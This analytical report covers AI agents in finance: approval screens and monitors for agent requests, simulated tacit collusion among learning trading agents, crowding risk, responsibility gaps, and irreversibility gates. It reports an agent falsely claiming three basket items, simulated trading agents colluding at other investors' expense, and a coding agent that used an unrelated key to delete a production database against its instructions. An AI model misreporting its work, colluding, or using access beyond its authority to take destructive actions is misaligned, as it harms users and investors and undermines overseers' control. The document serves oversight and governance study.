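The benefit of reorganising the facts is less certain. After adjusting for differences between participants and scenarios, the researchers estimated that the fourth screen reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 points compared with the third. Under their statistical model, there is a 95% probability that the true difference lies between a reduction of 19.7 points and an increase of 3.8 points (the 95% credible interval). The fourth screen probably helped, but the data are consistent with no effect. The researchers had not registered their analysis in advance and describe it as exploratory.

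The fourth screen did not help with violations that depended on a chain of several steps, which are the cases where reviewers most need help. People approved 7 of 30 such requests whether they saw the third screen or the fourth. Hossain and colleagues suggest that a single sentence may be too short to explain how data passed through several files.

A bank's reviewers would face a very different mix of requests from the experiment's. If 10 out of every 10,000 requests were unsafe and the experiment's percentages still applied, reviewers with the short description would approve five or six of the unsafe requests and refuse about 830 legitimate ones. With the fourth screen, they would approve two or three unsafe requests and refuse about 1,400 legitimate ones. In practice the percentages would probably change, because people who see almost only harmless requests tend to approve them out of habit.

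Better presentation can also make people too confident. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) had 12 people test a redesigned record of an agent's work. The participants found errors faster than with the original design, but their overall accuracy hardly improved, and they were more confident in the agent when they missed an error. In the invoice experiment, people's confidence matched their accuracy slightly better with the fourth screen than with the third. But every summary they saw was correct, so the experiment did not test what would happen if the monitor got one wrong.

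### What an approver needs to see

Whoever approves the invoice email needs to see the user's restriction, "summary totals only", in its original wording so that they can check the request against it. The approval screen also has to show the exact file and recipient, and the system should ask for approval again if either changes afterward.

These details should come from the system's records, because an agent's account of its own work can be wrong. In an earlier study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, an agent ordering food reported adding three items to the basket. The participant believed it, although the website's basket contained only two.

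The approver then needs to know how the request relates to earlier steps. For the invoice email, one sentence about the raw rows, with a link to the supporting events, may be enough. If the data passed through several files, the screen should probably show each stage, although nobody has yet tested whether that reduces mistakes. For the trade in the Barclays example, the screen should show that the system has no record of an independent approval. An employee approving a €90 refund should see how much the bank's agents have already refunded that customer.

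The approver should also see any gaps in the record. Hossain and colleagues suggest that the monitor could block clear violations automatically and send cases it cannot judge to a person, with a note of what information is missing. People would then have fewer requests to review, which matters because approvals take a lot of staff time at scale. If the monitor cannot establish where report.csv came from, the approver can open the file before deciding.

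## Trading agents at separate firms that harm the market together

An approval screen can show what one firm's agents have done, but not what agents at other firms are doing. Every firm can keep to its own limits while the firms together harm the market, as in the Flash Crash.

Trading agents at separate firms could harm the market together in two ways. They might learn to compete less hard, at other investors' expense. The evidence for this comes from simulations. They might also hold the same investments and all have to sell at once, as happened in August 2007 to funds whose strategies people had designed.

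### Why two traders gain by holding back

*AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) simulates a market in which trading agents learn by trial and error. In each period the agents trade a new short-lived asset, such as an option about to expire. The main version has two agents, and both are told what the asset will be worth at the end of the period.

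They trade alongside noise traders, who buy and sell at random, and investors who ignore short-term news and buy more when the price is below its long-run average. A market maker sets the price. It sees the total orders from the agents and noise traders, but not who sent them.

An agent that buys earns the difference between the asset's true value and its price on every unit. But each agent's buying pushes the price up for both. Suppose the asset is worth $12 more than average and each unit the agents buy raises the price by $1.

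| | Units bought by each agent | Rise in price | Profit for each agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both compete | 4 and 4 | $8 | $16 and $16 |
| Both hold back | 3 and 3 | $6 | $18 and $18 |
| Only the second holds back | 4.5 and 3 | $7.50 | $20.25 and $13.50 |

The first row is the competitive outcome, where neither agent can gain by changing its order alone. Both earn more in the second row, but each could gain by buying more while the other holds back. Human traders might secretly agree to hold back. Dou and colleagues asked whether trading agents could both hold back without any agreement or communication.

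Their agents use a method called Q-learning. Each agent keeps a table with an estimate of how much every order size will earn, now and later, in every situation. A situation consists of the last period's price and true value, and the current true value. After each trade, the agent updates one entry:

new estimate = (1 − *α*) × old estimate + *α* × (profit + *ρ* × best estimate in the next situation)

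Here *α*, set at 0.01, controls how quickly new results replace old ones, and *ρ*, set at 0.95, is the weight on future profits. The agents mostly choose orders at random at first, then increasingly choose the order with the highest estimate.

### Punishment after a large price move

When there is little random trading and many investors ignore short-term news, the agents learn a price-trigger strategy. They place small orders as long as the last price move was moderate. After a larger move, both place large orders for about two periods, which reduces their profits, and then return to small orders.

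The agents reach this outcome without reasoning about each other. Early on, while the other agent is still choosing at random, each agent estimates that large orders are the most profitable. Once both regularly place large orders, their profits fall, and so do their estimates for those orders. Small orders eventually have the higher estimate after a moderate price move, and placing them makes another moderate move likely. After a big price move, large orders still have the highest estimate, so the agents return to them, which works as a punishment although nobody programmed it as one.

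Dou and colleagues tested this by forcing one agent to place a larger order for a single period. That agent earned more in that period, and the other lost money. In the next period, both traded aggressively and lost money. When the researchers hid the last price from the agents, the extra profit disappeared, which is good evidence that the agents were using that price to detect large orders.

When the agents had the last price, their profits were about 10% above the competitive level, roughly three-quarters of the gain a perfect cartel would have made. The example gives a similar figure, since three-quarters of the way from $16 to $18 is $17.50, or 9% above $16.

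### A learning bias against large orders

Heavy random trading hides the agents' orders, so they can no longer tell from the last price whether one of them stopped cooperating. The agents still made more than the competitive profit, but for a different reason.

Suppose an agent places a large buy order when noise traders also happen to be buying. The price jumps and the agent loses heavily. It lowers its estimate of how profitable large orders are and stops placing them, so it may never get the results that would correct the estimate. If noise traders happen to sell instead, the agent makes an unusually large profit and keeps placing large orders until ordinary results bring the estimate down. Bad luck therefore has a more lasting effect than good luck, and large orders are the most exposed to it.

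Both agents end up trading cautiously, and each benefits from the other's caution. When the researchers forced one to trade more, it again made a larger profit at the other's expense. This time the other agent did not respond, and the first went back to its usual orders. Dou and colleagues call this route "artificial stupidity" and the price-trigger route "artificial intelligence".

### The cost to other investors

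Whichever way the agents came to collude, more collusion meant less informative prices, more mispricing and lower liquidity. The researchers measure how informative prices are by how much the agents' total orders vary compared with random orders, and mispricing by the average gap between the price and the true value. Liquidity is higher when a random order adds less to the market maker's own holdings.

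In the example, holding back reduces the agents' total order from 8 units to 6. If they cut every order by the same proportion, the price carries 44% less information by this measure. The gap between price and true value grows from $4 to $6. These figures describe a perfect cartel in a simplified market, so they are not estimates for real trading.

With little random trading, each simulated agent earned about 54 units of profit per period, almost all of it from the investors who ignored short-term news. Collusion accounted for only about 5 of those units, and the agents would have earned the rest anyway because they knew the asset's value. Collusion also weakened as more agents joined the market, although with little random trading this happened only from four agents upward.

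Market-making agents may have the same problem. *Market efficiency, informational asymmetry and pseudo-collusion of adaptively learning agents* (2024) describes a simulation by Cont and Xiong in which learning market makers settled on a wider gap between buying and selling prices than competition would produce.

### Doubts about speed and stability

The agents took between 20 million and 50 billion periods to settle on a strategy. If each period lasted one second, that would take more than three years of US trading hours in the fastest case and about 8,500 years in the slowest. At 1,000 periods a second, it would take between less than a day and more than eight years.

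Dou and colleagues point out that hedge funds often train such agents in simulated markets before using them in real ones, which deals with the time needed. But the agents in the experiment learned against each other, while a fund's simulator contains the fund's guess about its rivals. An agent trained there might not respond in the same way to a rival's actual agent.

The simulated market also follows the same statistical pattern throughout, whereas a real one can change before an agent has finished learning. The researchers acknowledge that there is no general proof that agents will settle on stable strategies in a market this complex, but they found similar results across a range of learning settings and when the market maker also used Q-learning.

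In an earlier draft, they explained that all the agents used the same algorithm with identical settings, which helps collusion but is not essential to it. They argued that real firms could become similar by building on the same underlying models. They also let the agents choose how sophisticated their learning would be, and found that the agents might all settle for a less advanced version.

Aaron Brown (2025), in *Wharton’s Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to the word "collusion", asking how there can be a secret agreement without an agreement, or wrongdoing without intent. Dou and colleagues instead define collusion by the agents' behaviour and profits. They accept that the learning bias might not count as collusion under the definition used in earlier research on pricing algorithms. The choice of word matters for legal responsibility, but it doesn't change the losses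 to other investors.

Later research covers other kinds of agent. *Beyond Supra-Competitive Outcomes* (2026) studies agents that carry out large trades, and *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) studies agents that run on language models. So far, the experiments show that agents can collude without communicating, but not that they are doing so in financial markets.

### August 2007 and funds with the same investments

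Firms can also harm one another without holding back or punishing anyone. In August 2007, many funds that used mathematical models to trade shares lost money at the same time. Drawing on a 2007 study by Khandani and Lo, Aldridge and Krawciw call this the closest precedent for crowding among AI agents.

In Khandani and Lo's account, one or more large funds had to reduce their borrowing quickly, so they sold investments. The sales moved prices against other funds that had independently built similar portfolios and had no formal connection to the sellers.

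Obeying a limit can make such losses worse, as in this invented example. Five funds each have $100 million of their own money and have borrowed $400 million more to hold $500 million of the same shares. Each fund may hold shares worth no more than five times its own money. An outside seller then pushes the share price down by 2%.

Each fund loses $10 million, leaving it with $90 million of its own money and $490 million of shares. Its limit is now $450 million, so it sells $40 million of shares. If every $100 million of sales lowers the price by 1%, the five funds' sales push it down another 2%. Each fund loses a further $9 million and has to sell $36 million more.

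After three rounds of losses, each fund is down about $26 million and still has to sell. If only one fund had these holdings and this limit, it would lose about $12 million in total, because its own sales would barely move the price. Its risk department would see the same holdings and limit in both cases.

### A model of two crowded agents

Aldridge and Krawciw simulated crowding with two agents in calm and stressed markets. The risk of a joint drawdown, in which both agents' investments fall from an earlier peak, rose from 39.2% in calm markets to 79.3% in stressed ones.

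Aldridge and Krawciw chose the simulation's settings to produce target figures, and all its data are synthetic. The simulation therefore illustrates how crowding can add to risk, but the increase is not evidence of how much risk crowding adds in practice.

A firm that measures only its own risk can miss this mechanism. Suppose two funds each have a 10% chance of a large loss in a given month. If their losses are independent, both lose in the same month 1% of the time. If they hold identical investments, both lose 10% of the time. Each fund would correctly report a 10% risk in either case, but a joint loss is ten times more likely when their investments are identical.

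### When different agents steady the market

Agents with different strategies may make a market more stable. In the five-fund example, suppose that two of the funds have no debt and each buy $50 million of shares when the price drops by 2%. The other three still have to sell $120 million between them, but net sales are only $20 million, so the price falls another 0.2% instead of 2%.

Mistakes can also cancel out if some agents overvalue a share and others undervalue it. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) cautions that this depends on the mistakes being independent. Agents trained on similar data, or running on the same model, may all make the same mistake.

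Variety among agents does not guarantee stability either. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (Gong, 2026) reviews older models in which traders' differing expectations were enough to produce bubbles and crashes. Gong's own framework treats variety as one of several influences on a market, along with how much infrastructure the agents share and how much supervisors can observe. The framework is conceptual, and Gong does not claim to have validated it.

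Aldridge and Krawciw describe a 2026 follow-up by Dou and colleagues in which learning agents received imperfect signals about a price bubble. In some conditions the agents failed to coordinate, which stabilised prices. In others they learned to ride the bubble together, which made prices less stable.

### What one firm can check

A firm could repeat some of Dou and colleagues' tests in its own simulator. It could introduce a jump in the last price and check whether its agent places unusually large orders in the next period. It could also remove the last price from the agent's information and check whether profits fall. But a firm whose agent fails these tests has little financial reason to change it, because the agent earns more by trading less aggressively.

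The firm has more reason to correct a learning bias, because its agent is missing profitable trades. But in their earlier draft, Dou and colleagues suggest that if one firm improves its agent, its rivals will improve theirs too, until none of them makes much profit.

Crowding is harder for a firm to detect in advance. The firm knows its own holdings and can calculate what it would lose if their prices fell, but it doesn't know how many other funds would have to sell at the same time. It could assume that some would and borrow less, but it would then probably earn less than its competitors in calm years.

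### What a supervisor can see, and what disclosure would add

A supervisor with access to several firms' records could add up the five funds' holdings and see $2.5 billion of the same shares, mostly bought with borrowed money. It could then calculate how much the funds would have to sell after a 2% fall. No single fund has the data to do this.

Learned collusion would be difficult to prove even if every order were recorded. Dou and colleagues built their own market, so they could compare their agents' orders with the competitive level. A supervisor would have to estimate that level. The supervisor might notice several firms trading aggressively after a large price move, but important news could also cause them to trade that way.

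There is no obvious fix. Limiting how much agents can remember might prevent price-trigger strategies, but Dou and colleagues warn that it could strengthen the learning bias.

Records of holdings also show crowding only after it has occurred. If firms had to disclose which models and data their agents depend on, a supervisor could identify agents likely to act alike before they bought the same shares. Current US filings give some information about AI use. Aldridge and Krawciw found that, of 75 large money managers that disclosed using AI in their SEC filings, only 24 reported a formal governance policy.

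The supervisor would need to combine a list of suppliers with data on holdings, borrowing and the limits that force each fund to sell. The list alone could miss different models that choose the same trades because they were trained on the same news, as well as agents from different suppliers that learn to hold back their trading. It could also overstate the link between funds that use the same model for different purposes.

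Confidential reports to a supervisor would probably be safer than public ones, which could help firms copy each other or predict when a rival will have to sell. If all five funds reported that they used the same model, the supervisor could ask when the supplier planned to update it, and could test what would happen if the new version led all five to sell on the same day.

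## Who answers when no single decision was wrong

When an AI agent's permitted actions add up to harm, a bank may know who has to pay for it but have nobody who is required to explain what happened.

Suppose a bank has three AI agents, each with its own manager. One approves credit cards, one personal loans and one car finance. Each agent may approve repayments of up to 15% of a customer's monthly income, after checking the customer's credit record for other debts. The records update once a month.

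A customer who earns £2,000 a month applies for all three products in one week. Each agent finds no other debt and approves repayments of £280 a month. The customer now owes £840 a month, or 42% of income. The bank's policy treats anything above 25% as unaffordable, but no manager has the job of adding up repayments across the three products. Several hundred other customers borrow in the same way and fall behind.

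### Four questions about responsibility

| Question | Answer at the invented bank |
|---|---|
| Who caused the harm? | The three approvals together, and whoever decided to run the agents separately |
| Who is legally liable? | Probably the bank, because it made the loans |
| Who must explain it? | Each manager can explain one product, but nobody has to explain the total |
| Who could have stopped it? | An executive with authority over all three products |

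The person or firm that acts is often not the one that can stop the harm or the one that is penalized for it. In the Flash Crash, the exchange could pause trading in E-minis, although it had not placed the orders. At Citigroup, a trader made the typing error and later cancelled the sale, but the firm paid the fines.

An accountability gap exists when nobody can be required to explain a harmful outcome and answer for it. The invented bank has such a gap, even though its customers can probably sue it and an executive could have stopped the lending.

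### The argument that nobody is to blame

The case for a gap in blame has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Each manager met every duty that the bank had given them.
2. None of those duties covered a customer's combined repayments.
3. A person is to blame for a harm only if they breached a duty.
4. So nobody is to blame for the unaffordable debt.

The argument considers only the three managers. Whoever set the bank's 15% limits may have had a duty to check the limits' combined effect. The conclusion follows only if the second premise holds for the whole bank.

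The third premise is reasonable for personal blame, but it does not apply to the other questions. A company can owe compensation without any one employee being at fault. A board can also require a manager to explain a loss before anyone knows whether the manager did something wrong. So even if the argument succeeds, it shows only that nobody deserves blame, and the bank can still decide who has to explain the total.

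### Matthias and the machines nobody could predict

In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias gave the best-known argument that responsibility gaps exist. He argued that people can fairly be held responsible for a machine only if they can control it and predict, at least in outline, how it will behave. A machine that keeps learning after release may act in ways that neither its makers nor its operator could have predicted. Matthias concluded that nobody has enough control to be responsible in such cases.

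*Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making* (Naumov and Tao, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of responsibility gap. In the kind Matthias described, the thing that acted is not a moral agent, so it cannot bear the responsibility that a person in its place would. The other kind comes from how a group makes decisions, and it can arise even if every member is human.

The invented bank has the group kind of problem. Three clerks with the same limits and the same outdated credit records would have made the same loans. The agents did what the bank expected, so Matthias's argument does not apply to them. It fits Dou and colleagues' simulated traders better, because they learned to punish large orders without being programmed to.

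Later philosophers disagreed about how serious such gaps are. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021), divided the problem into gaps in culpability, moral accountability, public accountability and active responsibility (the duty to prevent harm). In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), Daniel Tigard denied that technology creates a gap, because people can adapt how they hold one another responsible. Peter Königs asked in *Artificial Intelligence and Responsibility Gaps* (2022) why anyone should worry about a gap if there is one.

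Königs's question is worth asking about a bank. If the bank compensates its customers and corrects its limits, it may not matter much that nobody deserves blame. It is more serious if nobody has to explain what the agent's actions added up to, because the bank may then never find out that its limits need correcting.

### A strict test of who could have prevented the harm

Naumov and Tao use a definition of responsibility that can be applied to a bank's workflow. A participant is responsible for an outcome if, at some point, they had a choice that would have prevented it whatever the others did. A responsibility gap exists when an outcome occurs and no participant had such a choice.

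Jiang and Naumov illustrate this in *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (2025) with clemency for prisoners on death row. In many US states, a prisoner is spared only if a board and the governor both agree. Suppose the board refuses and the state executes an innocent person. The governor could not overrule the board, and the board could not have guaranteed a reprieve because the governor might have refused, so neither is responsible by this test.

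Many people would say the board is responsible, because its refusal made the execution certain. Jiang and Naumov acknowledge that philosophers have another definition, under which bringing about an outcome is enough to be responsible for it, so a responsibility gap under one definition may disappear under another.

Oddly, the same test finds a gap at the invented bank when each manager and agent are counted together as one participant. The bank's limit on combined repayments is £500, and repayments on any two of the loans come to £560. No participant could have kept the customer within the limit by refusing to lend, because the other two might still have lent.

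If the limit had been £700, any one of the three could have prevented the harm by refusing. All three would then be responsible, which Jiang and Naumov call diffusion of responsibility. They warn that it can lead to a "circle of blame", in which each participant blames the others. The agents behaved identically in both versions, so a small change in the bank's policy can make all three responsible where nobody was before.

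The test also ignores whether a choice was sensible. With a £700 limit, the card manager counts as responsible for not refusing a customer who, according to the available records, could easily afford a card.

### Why checking for gaps is hard

Jiang and Naumov studied how much computation it takes to check a decision procedure for gaps. They assumed that every participant acts once, in a fixed order, and knows all the earlier choices. The check has to answer a question with three layers:

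- for every combination of choices that ends in harm,
- is there a participant who had another choice,
- such that the harm would not have happened whatever the later participants did?

They proved this problem is Π₃-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems with three alternating layers of this kind. Computer scientists know of no method that solves all such problems quickly, and most doubt that one exists. Just 40 yes-or-no choices produce about 1.1 trillion combinations.

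De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues cite this result to argue that a bank cannot rely on exhaustive checking alone. That is a fair general warning, but the result concerns the worst case and does not show that gaps are common or that a particular bank's workflow is hard to check. For example, the three lending decisions have only eight combinations, which an employee could list on one page.

How the bank describes the procedure also affects how hard it is to check for gaps. Jiang and Naumov credit Shi with showing that a computer can do this efficiently when the description sets out every possible path as a tree. Checking becomes difficult when a compact set of rules stands for an enormous number of paths, because the tree is then enormous too.

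The proof shows that the check can be difficult with only three agents, as long as each can make many connected choices. Real AI agents may also act repeatedly and without full information, which the model leaves out.

A bank can avoid a responsibility gap without solving the general problem, by designing a workflow so that someone always has the power to prevent the harm.

### The author of the limits

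There is a strong case that the invented bank's problem was badly drafted authority rather than a real gap in blame. Its three agents could each commit a customer to 15% of income, or 45% in total, while the bank's policy limit was 25%. Whoever approved the agents' limits could have found the conflict by multiplying 15% by three, without predicting what any customer or agent would do.

Naumov and Tao's example of a university dean supports this view. The dean can decide a question alone but hands it to a committee of three, which votes by majority. No committee member can determine the result alone, so none is responsible under the test. The test holds the dean responsible because the dean could have decided the question either way before delegating it. An executive who divides lending among three agents is in a similar position.

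Malka Sprung, founder of the software company GOLDAi, similarly argues in a response to the FSB's consultation that human accountability works when people design the rules and handle the cases agents refer to them. She says reviewing agents' output in real time is not enough. Sprung discloses a commercial interest and a pending patent in software that would apply such rules, but her argument does not depend on the product.

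The objection also applies to several of the earlier cases. Someone at Citigroup set a limit of $2 billion per order without a hard block on the whole basket. Someone at a bank with ten refund agents would have to decide whether the agents share a limit. In each case, the maximum total was known in advance, even though the actual total was not.

### Totals that no author could have known

The objection is weaker when the harm depends on facts that whoever set the limits could not have obtained. It is fair to blame the seller in the Flash Crash for leaving out a price limit, but harder to blame it for the full size of the crash, which depended on how other firms traded.

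Authority may also be split between firms, so that no single party set all the limits. The funds that lost money together in August 2007 each set their own, and none could order the others to sell more slowly. A supervisor might have been able to act, but that would not mean it had caused the losses.

Responsibility can also be split between a firm and its suppliers. Aldridge and Krawciw describe a hypothetical hedge fund that trades on signals from another company's language model. The supplier upgrades the model, and the fund's pattern of returns changes without triggering an alert. The data feed, the model and the software that builds the portfolio all work. But the supplier may not know how the fund uses its model, and the fund may not know what changed in the upgrade.

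Someone is still responsible in these cases. The fund chose its supplier and could have insisted on notice of upgrades. But the fund's executive would answer for failing to prepare for this kind of event, which is a lesser fault than approving limits that plainly conflict. The objection is therefore convincing inside one firm with complete records, but much less convincing when the total depends on several firms.

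The Mills Review of AI in retail finance, commissioned by the FCA, treats the division of liability as a practical obstacle. According to A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review*, the July 2026 review expects that firms will demand their own human confirmation at each step if they cannot agree who pays for a loss caused by another company's agent.

### Air Canada and its chatbot

A court is likely to start with the company that used the AI system. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a British Columbia tribunal considered what the airline's chatbot had told Jake Moffatt, who was booking flights after a grandmother's death. The chatbot said that passengers could claim the bereavement discount within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but according to another page on the airline's website, they could not claim it after travelling. Air Canada refused the refund.

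Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and awarded about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

The ruling is a clear example of a company being held responsible for its software, but it comes from a small-claims tribunal and does not bind other courts. The chatbot also made one false statement, which a reviewer could have caught by checking it against the website, so the tribunal did not have to decide what happens when every statement or decision is acceptable and only their combined effect is harmful.

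*Mobley v. Workday*, a US case about job applications, comes closer to that problem. Derek Mobley claims that Workday's screening software discriminated against him at many employers. In 2024, a federal judge in California allowed him to argue that Workday had acted as the employers' agent, meaning someone who legally acts on another's behalf. In May 2025, she let an age-discrimination claim proceed for a group of applicants aged 40 and over, because their claims shared the question of whether the software disadvantaged older people.

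Those rulings suggest that a supplier may share liability with the firms that use its software, and that a court can look at the pattern of decisions across those firms. Both rulings were preliminary, and neither found that Workday had discriminated.

UK regulators also hold the firm responsible first. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports a joint statement by four of them that an agent's autonomy does not reduce the responsibility of the organisation deploying it. The invented bank would therefore gain little by proving that each agent obeyed its limit. But fining the bank or making it pay compensation does not identify who should have seen the total.

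### "Reasonable steps" under the UK's Senior Managers Regime

The UK's Senior Managers and Certification Regime makes certain individuals at financial firms answerable alongside the firm. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, regulators can act against a senior manager who did not take reasonable steps to prevent or stop a breach in the manager's area. Each manager's statement of responsibilities defines that area. Senior managers must also take reasonable steps to ensure effective control of their part of the business.

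A regulator would have to show that the invented bank broke a rule, that the breach fell within a particular manager's area of responsibility, and that the manager did less than was reasonable. The regime still requires personal fault, so it is consistent with the argument's third premise. It weakens the second premise, because a duty to control part of a business effectively is broader than a duty to keep each loan under 15%.

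If the card manager had no sign that customers were taking out several products at once, approving cards one at a time may have been reasonable. That would be much harder to defend once the first month's credit records showed the combined debts. The manager would then have a reason to raise the problem, even without the power to stop the other two agents.

The regime has no separate role for AI. Addleshaw Goddard expects attention to fall on the chief operations officer, who usually oversees technology. The chief risk officer normally oversees the firm's risk controls, so at the invented bank that officer would be the obvious person to ask about the total. The law firm doubts that other senior managers could avoid responsibility for AI in their own areas by pointing to those two.

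Addleshaw Goddard gives a hypothetical case that shows how uncertain the test is. A senior manager approves an AI tool after successful trials and a warning that it may sometimes behave unexpectedly. Customers get decisions in two days instead of a month. The result is the same as before in 95% of cases, but in the other 5% the tool fails badly, which would seriously harm 5,000 out of 100,000 customers.

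The law firm sees strong arguments that this manager is not personally culpable, but says the point is open to dispute. A manager who measured results after launch and quickly withdrew the tool would probably have a better defence than one who relied on the trials and waited for complaints.

Some firms have objected that it is too burdensome to hold managers to account for systems they do not fully understand. HCR Law's *FCA’s AI regulation of industry impacts* (2026) reports this objection and says the FCA considers it reasonable to expect managers to have some understanding of them. No firm told the Mills Review that the accountability model should change, though many wanted clearer guidance on it.

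Neither the regime nor the FCA's guidance automatically determines which manager is accountable for a result that three of them produced. In October 2026, the FCA published examples of good and poor practice in firms' use of AI. BCLP partner David Rundle said in Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026) that the examples did little to clarify what the regulator expects. A month later, the FCA reminded firms using AI agents that their obligations remain with the business and its senior managers, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026).

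### A named owner for the whole workflow

The obvious remedy is for the bank to name one person who answers for customers' combined borrowing. It might choose the head of consumer lending, who is senior to all three product managers. If the debts become unaffordable again, the bank and its regulator will know whom to ask.

Some evidence suggests that firms need to make this choice early. The FCA found that some firms had introduced AI tools before deciding how to govern them, according to National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services*. When risks emerged, staff had no clear route for raising them, and governance added later left gaps in accountability. The findings do not measure whether a named owner reduces losses.

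Naumov and Tao's main theorem helps explain what the owner needs. It applies to procedures with a yes-or-no outcome in which everyone can see all the earlier choices. Such a procedure has no gaps only if every path includes a point at which one person can guarantee either outcome. They call this an "elected dictatorship", and different people can hold the power on different paths.

A bank that wants to close the gap just for harmful outcomes needs only someone on every path who can prevent the harm. But an owner who can only stop the agents may stop them too often, so the bank should also hold someone accountable for customers it wrongly turns away.

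The owner must have the power and also know how to use it. In another of Naumov and Tao's examples, Alice hides a long and a short straw and Bob picks one. Bob could have picked the other, but blaming him would be unfair because he did not know which was which. An owner who sees only last month's credit records is in much the same position.

At the invented bank, the head of consumer lending would therefore need a shared record that updates with each approval, and the authority to set a limit across all three agents. If the combined limit were £500 and the first agent approved repayments of £280, the next could offer no more than £220. The head of lending would not have to review each loan. That matters because it is probably unrealistic to have a person involved in every action an agent takes, as Sarah Breeden of the Bank of England said in remarks reported in FStech's *Bank of England warns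 agentic AI could require new regulatory approach*.

De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues propose a more elaborate division of duties. Business managers are responsible for the agents and customer outcomes, risk staff challenge the measurements and oversee containment, and internal auditors test the controls. The board and senior management remain accountable for risk appetite and policy. Each collective outcome should be traceable to one of the architecture's six capabilities, and from there to a named role.

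The proposal makes the chief risk officer or a risk committee accountable for monitoring the agents' combined behaviour, and the business accountable for what each agent may do. This split could recreate the problem at a higher level. If the monitor never measured combined repayments, the business could say its limits worked as approved, and the risk officer could say the monitor measured what the policy specified. One person therefore still has to be accountable for the customer's total debt.

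Once a bank names an owner, the product managers may stop looking for problems outside their own product because they assume the owner will catch them. The bank could also give the title to someone who has no authority over the agents and would then take the blame for limits other people set. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues warn that an institution can adopt the documents of good governance without the substance. An auditor could test for this by asking the owner, during an exercise, to produce a customer's current total and halt all three agents.

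The owner also sees only what happens within the bank. If the customer took out a fourth loan from another lender in the same week, the head of consumer lending would not see it until the credit records updated.

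## Irreversibility gates, which stop an agent before an action that cannot be undone

On 24 April 2026, an AI coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms to manage bookings. The deletion took nine seconds, so even an owner with the power to halt the agent would have had no time to do so.

Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, wrote the first-hand account *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* about 30 hours after the deletion. The agent, the coding tool Cursor running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a test version of the system. When a set of credentials did not match, it found another digital key in an unrelated file and used it to send a delete command to Railway, the company that hosted the data. Railway's system carried out the command without asking for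 confirmation, and PocketOS could also no longer see its recent backups.

The agent had access to the database but no authority to delete it. Crane had created the key to manage web addresses and did not know that it could delete data. Nobody had asked for a deletion, and the agent's instructions prohibited destructive commands unless a user requested them. The harm came from one unauthorised step, so this is not a case of permitted actions adding up. But a control that pauses every action the firm can't undo could have stopped the deletion, even though the key was valid.

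PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup and spent the next day rebuilding later bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway then recovered the data, according to *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, by Railway employee Mahmoud Abdelwahab, and *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data*, from Tom's Hardware. Abdelwahab disputes Crane's claim that Railway offered only keys with full access. He says narrower ones existed, but the set-up process did not make the choice obvious.

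### One deletion, two routes

A person who deleted the same data through Railway's website would have had 48 hours to change their mind. The agent sent its command through the programming interface, where deletion was immediate. Another customer had lost data that way on 13 April, and a Railway employee explained the difference in a support thread, *Postgress volume lost*.

Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announced on 1 May that deletions through the programming interface would also wait 48 hours. The change makes mistaken deletions recoverable without improving the agent. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) argues more generally that a more capable model can't reverse a payment that has settled. To reduce the damage from mistakes, a firm has to change the tools, for example by adding an undo function or leaving irreversible steps until last.

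A bank could hold an agent's payments for an hour before sending them. That works for a supplier's invoice due next week, but not for a customer who needs the money to arrive now.

### Five classes of action

An irreversibility gate stops an agent before an action that cannot be undone, then either requires approval or blocks the action. It needs a way to identify these actions. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) proposes five Reversibility Classes, R0 to R4. The banking examples in the table are illustrative and do not come from the paper.

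| Class | Meaning | Suggested policy | Banking example |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing outside the agent changes | Act | Look up a balance |
| R1, restorable | The agent can put everything back exactly as it was | Act, then notify | Draft a payment without sending it |
| R2, compensable | A known further step gives an acceptable result at a limited cost | Ask, or use a pre-approved budget | Refund a card purchase |
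| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time | Close an account |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing can recall or make up for the effect | Never act alone | Send an instant payment, or disclose customer data |

R1 applies only when the system holds a complete record of the earlier state, the agent already has permission to restore it without anyone's help, and nobody outside has seen the change or acted on it. A draft payment meets these conditions only while it stays inside the bank.

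The same type of action can fall into different classes. A card refund is R2 if the bank can charge the customer again at a known cost, but R3 if it has to persuade the customer to return the money. Waghmare and Sufi's software therefore uses the details of each request as well as the name of the tool. Closing an account is R3 because the bank may be able to reopen it, but only after new checks, and the customer's bills may go unpaid in the meantime.

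### Payment finality and recall

A payment becomes final when the payment system's rules no longer allow the sender or the sender's bank to cancel it. A bank can usually withdraw a payment scheduled for tomorrow, but an instant payment becomes final within seconds.

After that, the sending bank can request a recall by asking the recipient's bank to return the money. The recipient's bank generally needs its customer's agreement. A supplier that received the same payment twice will probably agree, but a fraudster may already have moved the money elsewhere.

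R4 is the safer class for an instant payment, because the bank can't know in advance whether the recipient will cooperate with a recall. Zhai and colleagues also list a settled financial transaction as irreversible. A literal reading of the five classes could put the payment in R3, since a recall is an outside process that sometimes works. A person has to approve the payment in either class.

### How a gate handles a payment

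Suppose an agent at a bank proposes an instant payment of €4,000 to a supplier.

1. **Classify the call.** The gate looks up the payment tool and the details of the request, and uses the class of the most serious effect. It treats any tool it does not recognise as R4.
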